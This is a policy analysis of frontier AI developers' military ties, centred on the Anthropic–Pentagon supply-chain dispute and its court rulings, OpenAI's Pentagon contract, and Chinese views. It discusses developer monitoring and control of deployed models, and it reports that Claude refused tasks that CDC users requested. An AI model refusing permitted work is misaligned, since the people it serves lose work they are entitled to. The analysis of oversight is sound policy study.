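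Quinn Emanuel's *Litigator of the Week* (2026) called the DJI and Hesai rulings the sharpest judicial scrutiny yet of how the Pentagon makes these listings. But the most detailed rulings involve makers of drones, car sensors, drugs and phones, and none is about a language model. Judges could examine how people use a drone or what a laboratory did in a drug study. They may find it harder to judge the military value of a general-purpose model, and might defer more to the Pentagon.

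### Zhipu and the export blacklist

Zhipu is the most direct example of the US government rejecting a frontier developer's account of itself. The Commerce Department put the company and several subsidiaries on the Entity List in January 2025. Suppliers have since needed a license to send Zhipu any goods, software or technology covered by US export rules, and the department normally refuses to grant one. The listing does not prohibit Americans from using Zhipu's models.

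The department used a single sentence to accuse Zhipu of helping to modernize China's military. It did not name a contract, a product or a military unit, so Zhipu had almost nothing specific to rebut when it denied the accusation. Outsiders cannot tell from the visits that the House committees reported in November 2026 what evidence the department had almost two years earlier.

A committee of officials from several departments can add a company to the Entity List if specific facts give the committee reasonable cause to believe that the company has acted against US national security, or that there is a significant risk it will. So even if Zhipu could prove that it did no military work in January 2025, the committee could still list it if there was a significant risk that it would act against US national security later.

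Zhipu would also find it harder to get a court to examine the evidence. WuXi won its injunction under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges overturn arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. In 2018 Congress exempted export-control decisions from that law's provisions on judicial review. Zhipu can ask the committee that listed it to reconsider, but a judge might never review the evidence, even if officials misread a document as badly as the Pentagon misread WuXi's shareholding.

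## American AI companies' military contracts and the limits they set

The Pentagon lists Chinese companies because it considers them too close to a foreign military. In March 2026 it labeled Anthropic, an American developer, a security risk because the company, which was already working with the US military, would not let it use Claude for two purposes. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI have also made their models available to the US military, so none of the five can claim to be purely civilian. They can still claim to prohibit certain military uses, and the Anthropic dispute is the best evidence of how credible such a claim is.

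### From broad bans to narrow ones

Three of the companies changed their published positions on military work within about thirteen months:

| Company and date | Earlier limit | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No use for "military and warfare" | Users must not harm people or "develop or use weapons" |
| Meta, November 2024 | No use of Llama for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" | The same ban, with an exception for US agencies and contractors working on "defense and national security applications" |
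| Google, February 2025 | No weapons meant to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people" | Work in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" |

OpenAI's rule on military use now depends on what the customer does, whereas the old one depended largely on who the customer was. Almost any contract with an army would have broken the old rule, but under the new one an army could use ChatGPT to write personnel reports. An outsider who hears of a military contract can therefore no longer conclude that OpenAI has broken its commitment. When it changed the rule, OpenAI said that it was already working on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that some national-security work fitted its mission.

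Days after Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had built ChatBIT from a Llama model, Meta announced an exception to its ban on military use, allowing American defense agencies and contractors such as Lockheed Martin to use Llama. One contractor, Scale AI, was adapting it to help plan operations and find adversaries' vulnerabilities. Meta's terms therefore allowed American forces to use Llama in ways that remained forbidden to the PLA. That is an understandable choice for an American company, but the ban is no longer much evidence that Llama is meant for civilian use.

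Google pledged in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, after employees protested against its part in Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. It said at the time that it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. The 2025 version of the pledge has no list of forbidden applications. Google instead promises human oversight and due diligence, and its standard of "widely accepted principles" is much more open to interpretation than a ban on weapons.

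These changes show how easily a developer can withdraw a limit it set for itself, though I don't think they show that the earlier statements were lies. Each company only had to edit a web page or announce an exception, and no customer or foreign government had to agree. A rival that took OpenAI's 2023 policy as a forecast would have been wrong within about a year. Narrower limits may last a little longer, since a company that already sells to an army has less to gain by dropping them, but they also rule out much less.

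### Small contracts and strong ties

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Google and xAI received awards with the same ceiling that month, and OpenAI had received one in June.

These sums are small relative to the companies' revenue. If Anthropic had earned the full amount evenly over the agreement's term, it would have received $100 million a year. It reported annualized revenue of more than $5 billion in August 2025 and about $14 billion the following February, so the agreement was worth at most 2% of revenue at first and about 0.7% by the time of the dispute. The same $100 million a year would be about 0.03% of the roughly $350 billion that Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in during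 2024.

Anthropic's ties to the military went beyond revenue, which alone would suggest that any of these companies could walk away. It had built a separate line of models, Claude Gov, for national-security customers and had spent 18 months being vetted for a Top Secret facility clearance. Defense contractors had built Claude into their own products. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which suggests that they were hard to replace quickly.

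The government also had much more leverage over Anthropic than the contract's value would suggest. When Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced the break on February 27, 2026, he said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Those companies include some of the largest cloud providers, which sell access to Claude and supply the computers it runs on. A developer that could easily afford to lose 0.7% of its revenue might not be able to afford losing those providers. The California judge, Rita Lin, later ruled that Hegseth had no legal authority for such a broad ban, but a company deciding whether to resist the Pentagon can't count on winning in court six months later.

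In May 2026 the Pentagon reached agreements to put several companies' models on classified networks for "lawful operational use". The phrase adds no limits beyond those already in the law. Classified networks are also where outsiders are least able to find out what a model is doing.

### How Anthropic lost its place

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work was much looser than its policy for ordinary customers. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic therefore never claimed that Claude Gov was civilian, and its surveillance limit did not protect people outside the United States.

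The Pentagon had cleared Anthropic for classified work and signed the July 2025 agreement while the two limits were in force. The dispute began that fall, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two limits.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to select and kill targets by itself, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes it possible to learn things about Americans that existing law was not written to address. This second argument explains why a promise to obey the law did not satisfy Anthropic, since the promise would still permit surveillance if the law had not caught up with the technology.

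Pentagon officials thought the law and military commanders, not suppliers, should set the limits. On January 9, Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. At a meeting with Amodei on February 24, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

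Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label about an hour later and made the formal determination on March 3, under two laws.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, made the Pentagon's written case in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and he complained that the company wanted an "approval role" in operations. He later explained that this referred to a December meeting where Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic had apparently meant this as flexibility, but Michael took it to mean that an officer might have to call a company in San Francisco during a battle, which a military can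 reasonably object to.

Michael's behavior was harder to reconcile with his memo. On March 4, the day after the formal determination, he emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing that "we are very close here."

### Two courts and two definitions

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. Lin temporarily blocked one of them in March. She wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command, as quoted in Fortune (2026). In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering in military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

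Lin's final ruling on August 27 went against the government on nearly every point. The law she applied defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national-security system. By then the government had largely abandoned the claim that Anthropic had a back door into its deployed models. According to the evidence, Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. A model does not change by itself, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version before approving it.

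The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, mainly because of the company's public criticism. Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She pointed out that Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential to national security only days before he called it a threat. Government agencies had also continued to discuss using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, after the designation.

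Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, criticized the decision on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position. He argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. This argument is better than the one about back doors because it doesn't depend on Anthropic being malicious. The appeals court accepted a similar argument a month later.

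On September 25, two of the three judges on a D.C. Circuit panel upheld the other designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The 2018 law in that case defines the risk more broadly, covering the chance that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it so as to "deny" its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the definition requires no bad motive and "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

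The majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused tasks government users requested and that a dispute over its use in a military operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform. Lin's account makes both points look weaker. The refusals she discussed happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem once it knew. Amodei had also told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to the operation. However, the appeals judges were asking only whether the Pentagon had enough support for its conclusion, and they deferred to it considerably on national security.

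The two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested, since the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the courts disagreed about motive. Lin found retaliation, while the appeals majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation. Lin was also reviewing the president's order and Hegseth's wider ban, where the signs of anger were much clearer.

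For now, Anthropic cannot supply Claude for the Pentagon's systems, directly or through contractors. Lin's ruling removed the ban on unrelated business with those contractors. On October 13, the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling still stood when Morse wrote on November 20.

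### When enforcing a limit counts as a risk

Lin and Katsas seem to disagree about whether Anthropic can control Claude mostly because they were considering different versions of it. Lin was describing the model the Pentagon already had, which Anthropic could not alter. Katsas was also considering the next version, since Anthropic shapes each new one through training. He wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." He had made the same point at the hearing in May, saying that AI would be totally different in three months, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

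Both descriptions are accurate. A military can freeze a model and test it, but it will soon want a better one, which only the developer can train. The developer's influence therefore lies mainly in what it might do to future versions. The majority considered that influence, combined with Anthropic's refusal to allow all lawful uses, enough to make the company a risk even if its intentions were "noble".

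This reading could apply to almost any frontier developer. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical commentary from a technology trade association, the majority took "manipulate" to mean only skillfully arranging, operating or controlling, and "deny" to mean only declining to grant or allow. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. The Secretary must still find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available, but the majority did not apply this test strictly. It accepted that the Pentagon could make a "clean break" to avoid a slow review of everything its contractors did with Claude.

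Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant to stop deceptive and subversive acts, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The ruling creates an awkward choice for a developer that announces a limit. If the limit is only a contract clause, an outsider has little reason to think it will hold in a war. Lin found that Anthropic's two limits were only contract clauses, which the company could not technically enforce or directly monitor. A developer could make a limit more believable by training the model to refuse the forbidden tasks. Under the majority's reasoning, however, that ability is grounds for excluding the company, so a Pentagon system can have a strong limit only if the Pentagon accepts it.

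A developer can still keep its limits by giving up the contract. Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon to another supplier, and Anthropic's refusal under threat is good evidence that it meant what it said about the two uses. But the refusal limited only the military's use of Claude, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines" for its work on classified networks. Its technology must not carry out mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons, or make high-stakes automated decisions. The first two are close to Anthropic's limits. But OpenAI's contract lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", a phrase Anthropic had refused.

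Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, an essay on the dispute, notes speculation that OpenAI's safeguards must be weaker than Anthropic's, or even ineffective, because Hegseth had just refused to give Anthropic the same ones. Amodei called them "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. His company competes with OpenAI and had just lost the work, so his opinion should be checked against the contract, and OpenAI has published enough of it to do so.

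The contract's clause on autonomous weapons is weaker than OpenAI's red line. It bars the system from directing these weapons on its own only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon writes its own policy, so it could later relax any requirement that comes from that policy. The contract also cites the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, but the passage OpenAI quotes is about testing and verification.

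OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, and that later changes would not loosen the limits. This is at least partly plausible for the directive, which the contract cites by date. But the phrase "law, regulation, or Department policy" has no date, and a government lawyer could easily argue that it means whatever the policy is at the time. The rest of the contract might settle the question, but OpenAI has published only excerpts.

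OpenAI's surveillance terms improved after criticism. The original text barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which seemed to allow some monitoring and the use of data that companies sell openly. On March 2 OpenAI announced an addition that prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans, including with commercially acquired personal data. It also said the Pentagon had affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use the service without a new agreement. The Intercept (2026) saw the company's shifting explanations that week as a reason for more doubt. The new wording closes a real gap, but it covers only intentional or deliberate use. Analysts who collect Americans' messages while monitoring foreigners could say they did not intend to track Americans.

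OpenAI relies more on how it supplies the model than on the contract to enforce its red lines. The Pentagon uses the model through a cloud service and doesn't receive a copy to run on weapons or other equipment in the field. OpenAI runs its own safety software, including classifiers that look for forbidden uses, and some of its engineers with security clearances work with the government. OpenAI says this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines. If so, it has considerably more control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov, where a monitoring tool recorded risk scores that Anthropic could not see.

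The cloud restriction would keep the model off a drone that has to fly without a data link, but it may not prevent autonomous killing in general. A model in a data center could choose targets and send them to a connected weapon. Whether that counted as "independently" directing the weapon would depend on how much a human did in between. OpenAI's classifiers and engineers might detect such a use, but it might be hard to tell from a stream of classified requests whether an officer had really considered each target.

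OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, but does not expect that to happen. Ending it would take some courage after what happened to Anthropic. The appeals majority's definition of a supply-chain risk would seem to fit a company that runs its own filters on the Pentagon's system at least as well as it fits one that cannot see the prompts. The Pentagon agreed to OpenAI's filters and has not called them a risk, which suggests that officials object less to a developer's technical control than to its refusal. OpenAI's limits may well hold as long as the two sides agree on what they mean, but outsiders cannot tell what would happen if they disagreed.

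### Claude and the Maven system

The war with Iran began on February 28, 2026, the day after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. The military had six months to phase Claude out, so the order did not prevent its use in the war. Maven began as the drone-footage program that Google left and is now a targeting system built by the software company Palantir. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The system reportedly ran Claude at the time.

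One of the strikes hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. In June, according to The Next Web, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision in such strikes, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this one.

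Lin's findings make his ignorance easy to believe. Anthropic supplies a model to the Pentagon or a contractor and has little further role in deployment. It cannot see the prompts, so it cannot tell whether an analyst asked Claude to summarize a report, rank a list of buildings or check a set of coordinates. It does know which model it supplied, what terms the customer accepted and how the model performed in its own tests, and it may hear from customers when something goes wrong. From this it could say only whether Claude was suitable for a task.

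Amodei's statement about the human decision must therefore rest mostly on what the Pentagon's rules require or what officials told him, since Anthropic could not observe the decisions. Even if the statement is correct, it is little evidence of how carefully anyone checked the targets. A thousand targets in a day averages one about every 86 seconds, but many people share that work, and planners had presumably prepared a lot of the targets before the war. The average therefore doesn't prove that the checks were hasty, and a developer that cannot see the process cannot find out whether they were.

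The reported use probably did not break Anthropic's limits either. If an officer approved each strike, Claude was supporting lethal warfare without conducting it autonomously, and the policy allowed that. Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons never covered most of what a targeting system does, so someone who had heard only of the ban might be surprised to find Claude in one.

A developer could try to learn more by asking the contractor that runs its model. Anthropic appears to have done this after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. According to media reports that Anthropic itself submitted to the appeals court, it raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the raid. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Lin found no evidence that it had tried to stop anything. Michael nevertheless cited an Anthropic executive's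 questions in his memo as a reason to distrust the company, writing that they had "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Other developers on classified networks have presumably noticed that a company can lose its contracts by asking how the military used its model.

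## Whether American civilian claims deserve the same discount

American officials tend to assume that a Chinese developer's assurances won't hold once the state wants its model. After the Pentagon punished Anthropic, some Chinese commentators began to write much the same about American developers. Chinese officials, by contrast, have said very little publicly about whether anyone should believe American AI companies, though they do criticize how the US military uses AI.

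### What Chinese officials and scholars have said

In March 2026, a reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning about Pentagon talks with AI companies on automated reconnaissance of China's power grids. She replied that Washington asks major tech companies "to directly serve US geopolitical, political and military targets" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026). Her reply alleges a structural tie between the companies and the US government, but she named no company and did not mention any company's claim to be civilian.

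The defense ministry has engaged even less with the question. A week later, a reporter asked Jiang Bin, the ministry's spokesman, about the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of American companies' AI. He warned against giving algorithms power over life and death and brought up *The Terminator*. In July, according to Xinhua, he opposed an AI arms race and the "overstretching" of national security. Asked in September about the US military's wide use of AI, he called for weapons to stay under human control. None of the three answers relied on American developers' usage policies.

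Chinese scholars have been more specific. *Drawing the Line* (2026), from Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, examines a classified agreement that Google reportedly signed with the Pentagon in April 2026. The agreement allows "any lawful government purpose". It includes language against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without proper human supervision, but it gives Google no veto over lawful government decisions. The center concludes that companies' public principles "may not fully translate into verifiable constraints" on classified networks. It adds that the Pentagon's use of several suppliers weakens each one's ability to enforce its own rules. The center is clearly discounting the companies' claims, and it does so fairly carefully, because it relies on contract terms rather than the companies' nationality.

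Two other scholars made related points in a China Daily interview that Fudan republished as Yang (2026), *江天骄解读Anthropic与人工智能军事应用风险及其治理*. Jiang Tianjiao, of the same center, warned that forced militarization could blur the line between the commercial and military sectors and make security reviews "purely cosmetic". Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University, said that commercial confidentiality and state secrecy both make outside verification harder.

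Some of this distrust predates the Anthropic dispute. When OpenAI dropped its ban on military use in 2024, Global Times reporters 赵 and 任 called the change the tip of an iceberg in *警惕!美军动向:与美科技巨头加速勾连,生成式AI军事化*. They noted that OpenAI's spokesman would not say whether the new ban on "harm" covered all military uses. Their evidence came largely from American news outlets.

The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* surveys commentary from Chinese social media and from official and semi-official outlets. Several commentators argued that companies can choose whether to do defense work but cannot dictate how an army uses the product. Others asked how far anyone can trust American AI if the government can compel access to it. The survey warns that Beijing benefits from portraying American AI governance as chaotic. It doesn't count how many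 articles made each argument, so it cannot show how common these views are.

China's own blacklists are another clue. On June 22, 2026, in response to the Pentagon's latest 1260H list, China barred exports of dual-use goods to ten American companies and told government buyers to avoid products from 46. *China adds 10 US firms to export control list* (Tao and Qi, 2026) names all ten. Most make drones, radar or other defense equipment, two are rare-earth companies, and none develops frontier AI. The 46 include the drone maker Anduril, Lockheed Martin and other arms manufacturers, according to *中国财政部：政府采购活动中对46家美国企业采取相关措施* (俄罗斯卫星通讯社, 2026), a report from the Chinese service of Russia's Sputnik news agency.

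Li Yong, a Chinese trade expert, told Tao and Qi that Beijing targets only military supplies and manufacturing, and that Washington invents military links for companies that have none. Beijing's measures are narrower, but that doesn't show that it considers American AI developers civilian. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, so a procurement ban on them would achieve almost nothing.

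The documented discounting therefore comes mainly from scholars and state media. China's intelligence services probably do not take American usage policies at face value either, especially since Chinese military writers have treated Google DeepMind as an extension of the American state. But this is an inference, as officials have not said so.

### The charge that Washington practices fusion too

Chinese writers often reply to American complaints about military-civil fusion by pointing out that the United States does the same thing. *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响* (Liu and Li, 2024), a Chinese journal article on US military strategy, lists the "fusion" of military and civilian industry and technology among the Pentagon's measures, using the same Chinese word for "fusion" that appears in the name of Beijing's own strategy. *Silicon soldiers of fortune* (Zhao, 2025) describes an American "tech-security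 complex" that joins government agencies, technology companies, investors and members of Congress. *The rise of the US 'digital-military-industrial complex'* (Shi, 2025) begins with a headset that Anduril built for soldiers.

Zhao's main examples are Palantir, Anduril and SpaceX. Palantir and Anduril openly seek military business, so their work is weak evidence about a company like Google, which earns nearly all its money elsewhere. Zhao's argument became stronger in May 2026, when OpenAI, Google and other large technology companies agreed to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks.

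Zhang Jie, a Chinese financial commentator, goes further in 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *专家：美国打压中国AI企业意在维护全球霸权* (2026), arguing that AI is hard to divide into military and civilian kinds and that the United States has already arranged to convert its civilian technology to military use. He says American officials therefore know that other countries' technology companies could quickly become military resources too. Zhang means this to explain why Washington enlarged its list, but if he is right, Washington also has good reason to doubt Alibaba's claims about the future.

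There is much less evidence of how third countries see the two sides. Asia Times, a regional outlet, suggests the two powers are competing over which can use private companies more effectively "and more legitimately". The British journalist Mark Urban wrote about Silicon Valley's weapons makers in the London Times, and the Global Times translated the article as *英媒：硅谷造武器，这些科技从业者还可信吗* (2026). Urban's concern is nearly the opposite of the Chinese one. He reports that people in defense and intelligence worry about the US military's growing dependence on companies such as Amazon and Oracle, and he sees a risk that companies will try to steer military decisions.

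These are journalists' views, and governments may disagree. Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices in February 2025, but on general security grounds, so the ban is not good evidence of what the Australian government thinks about DeepSeek's ties to the PLA or OpenAI's ties to the Pentagon.

### The 1260H test in reverse

One way to test the Chinese charge is to imagine a Chinese version of the 1260H statute that replaces "Chinese" with "American" and the PLA with the Pentagon. Its three main criteria would be state assistance through a program that military planners began, a close association with the armed forces, and a contribution to the defense industry.

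Most of the evidence is public. The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2025), announced the awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. More than a year later, The Intercept obtained over 400 pages of the contract documents through a lawsuit. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". According to Axios' *Tech's dance with the Pentagon speeds up* (2025), the Army announced in June 2025 that it would make OpenAI's product head, Kevin Weil, and executives from Meta and Palantir lieutenant colonels in its reserve.

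| Mirrored criterion | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| State assistance | Probably met: 2025 prototype award | Probably met: 2025 prototype award | Probably met in 2025 |
| Association with the military | Met: classified-network agreement, reserve commission for an executive | Met: classified-network agreement | Met until 2026, doubtful since the Pentagon excluded it |
| Contribution to the defense industry | Met | Met | Met on the past use of Claude |

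The state assistance criterion is only "probably" met because a payment for work is not a subsidy. But these payments were for developing new prototypes, and US courts have accepted much weaker evidence of state assistance in the DJI case. The statute also counts a military production license as a sign of fusion, and the nearest American equivalent is the Top Secret facility clearance that Anthropic sought.

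OpenAI and Google would meet this test more clearly than Alibaba does on the Pentagon's published grounds, which mention only links to two civilian arms of the Chinese government. An American official who thinks those grounds alone justify listing Alibaba can hardly object if Beijing calls OpenAI a military company.

The analogy fails in other ways. A link to China's industry ministry is at least slightly suspicious because the ministry oversees the agency that runs the country's defense industry. The US Commerce Department has no such role. If Beijing copied the criterion anyway, the agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024 to let a Commerce Department institute test their models for safety would count as links. The 1260H list covers only companies that operate in the United States, so a literal Chinese copy would probably leave out OpenAI and Anthropic but might include Google,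 which has offices in China.

A larger difference is that the Pentagon announced its ties to American developers. A list like 1260H is most useful for exposing links that a company hides. Beijing would learn nothing new about OpenAI from such a list, and could not use it to determine whether OpenAI will keep the limits it has announced.

### What each government can compel

A rival that knows about a developer's contracts still has to consider what the developer's government could demand. China's intelligence law imposes a duty to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work, and people who obstruct that work can face up to 15 days' detention or criminal charges. Article 35 of the Data Security Law (2021) also requires organizations to cooperate when police or state security agencies collect data for national security.

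Lawyers disagree about how far China's intelligence law reaches. In 2018 Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, gave American regulators an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, in which the firm argued that Chinese law did not oblige Huawei to plant back doors. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied in *The Zhong Lun Declaration on the Obligations of Huawei and Other Chinese Companies under Chinese Law* (2019) that such readings matter little where legal limits do not effectively bind the government. Jeremy Daum, who runs a translation project for Chinese laws, is much more skeptical of the alarm over the statute, but he still titled his 2024 analysis *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, and Why It Doesn't Matter*. If they are right, a rival learns less from the law's wording than from the absence of anyone who could enforce its limits.

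China's National Defense Mobilization Law (2010) goes beyond intelligence by allowing local governments to requisition civilian resources once the national legislature's standing committee has ordered mobilization. Article 55 obliges every organization to accept a lawful requisition. The law defines civilian resources as facilities, equipment, premises and other materials. That definition plainly covers a data center, but less clearly covers a trained model or the labor of the engineers who maintain it.

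The US Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, is broader in that it does not require a war or a mobilization order. Section 101 lets the president make companies accept and prioritize contracts that he considers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", and it covers services as well as goods. A company that willfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000, and its executives risk up to a year in prison.

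It is unclear whether the act could have forced Anthropic to supply Claude without its two limits. Under the act's regulations, a supplier can normally reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that an unrestricted Claude was a different product, and the government could have replied that it was the same model with two clauses removed from the contract. Anthropic's argument might be stronger if officials wanted it to retrain Claude to refuse fewer requests, since that looks much more like ordering a new product. Hegseth chose the supply-chain label instead of invoking the act, so no court has decided the question.

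American intelligence agencies have compulsory powers as well. Congress added Section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008 to let officials direct communications providers to give "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" for spying on foreigners abroad. A reader in Beijing will find this uncomfortably similar to China's intelligence law, but the American provision is narrower, and a provider can ask a special court to set a directive aside.

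Both governments have legal powers to demand a great deal from an AI developer. The main difference is what a company can do after it receives a demand. In 1952, steel companies challenged President Truman's wartime seizure of their mills and won in the Supreme Court. It is hard to imagine a Chinese court ruling against Xi Jinping in the same way.

### Refusal, courts, contracts and ownership

Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon and gave its reasons. No leading Chinese developer is known to have done anything similar. This may partly be because the PLA seldom needs to ask. Kania found that fusion relies mainly on incentives, and a company that dislikes military work can quietly decline to bid. But public defiance in China is also risky. In 2020 regulators halted the stock market debut of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, days after Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticized them in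 a speech. A rival therefore cannot rely on public objections to tell reluctant Chinese suppliers from willing ones.

Access to the courts differs more sharply. Article 13 of China's Administrative Litigation Law prevents courts from hearing suits over "national defense, foreign affairs and other acts of state", so a Chinese developer probably could not challenge an order to help the PLA. In American courts, Chinese firms have sued the Pentagon and sometimes won, and Anthropic has won one case against the US government and lost another.

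The contrast is less complete for contracts. The PLA publishes thousands of procurement notices, which have taught researchers a lot about its smaller suppliers. The Pentagon announces major awards but usually keeps the terms private. The documents that The Intercept obtained were heavily redacted, and by September 2026 they included a classified-network contract for only one company, OpenAI. Even so, they revealed that the Pentagon wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", as Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. That is an awkward request for a company whose safeguards depend partly on refusals. A journalist could get this from the Pentagon through the Freedom of Information Act, but nobody has a comparable way to get contracts from the PLA.

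The Chinese state can influence companies through ownership and party presence in ways that have no close American counterpart. China's Company Law requires companies to provide the necessary conditions for Communist Party organizations to operate inside them. A state-backed fund also bought 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary in 2023, although the purpose seems to have been to control online content, not to help the PLA. A party cell in a software company may likewise spend most of its time on study sessions, but it still gives officials a channel into the company that a rival state cannot observe.

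The US government does not control OpenAI, Google or Anthropic through shares, and a reserve commission for one executive is a much weaker link than a party committee. But Washington has become more willing to own parts of strategic companies, so the two systems differ less in state ownership than they did a few years ago. In 2025 it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, and the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, one of the two rare-earth companies on China's June list.

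### Whether punishment cancels the advantage

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese AI, thought the Pentagon had given up much of what distinguished the American system. In Vox's *The one question everyone should be asking after OpenAI’s deal* (2026), he said the Pentagon's threats against Anthropic "copy the worst aspects of China’s military-civil fusion strategy". He argued that forcing companies to help may bring the military some technology quickly but destroys the trust that long partnerships need.

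Ding's comparison may even be too kind to the Pentagon. No public record shows a Chinese minister giving an AI developer a deadline and threatening to ruin its business. But China is so secretive that a similar threat there would probably never become public, so the lack of a record is a poor basis for comparison.

The same Vox article gives the usual reply that Anthropic could object openly and go to court, which would be unthinkable for a Chinese firm. The lawsuits also produced evidence that neither side had volunteered, including the finding that Anthropic could not directly monitor how the Pentagon used Claude. Beijing's analysts can read the judges' opinions, so they now know much more about the limits on Claude than American analysts know about any limits on Qwen.

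Duffy is less reassured in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. She points out that Anthropic had assumed it was free to walk away, as OpenAI assumes now. If the government can punish a company for leaving, every other developer's limits become less believable. Sun Chenghao argued similarly from Beijing that the industry learns from such punishment to put contracts before constraints.

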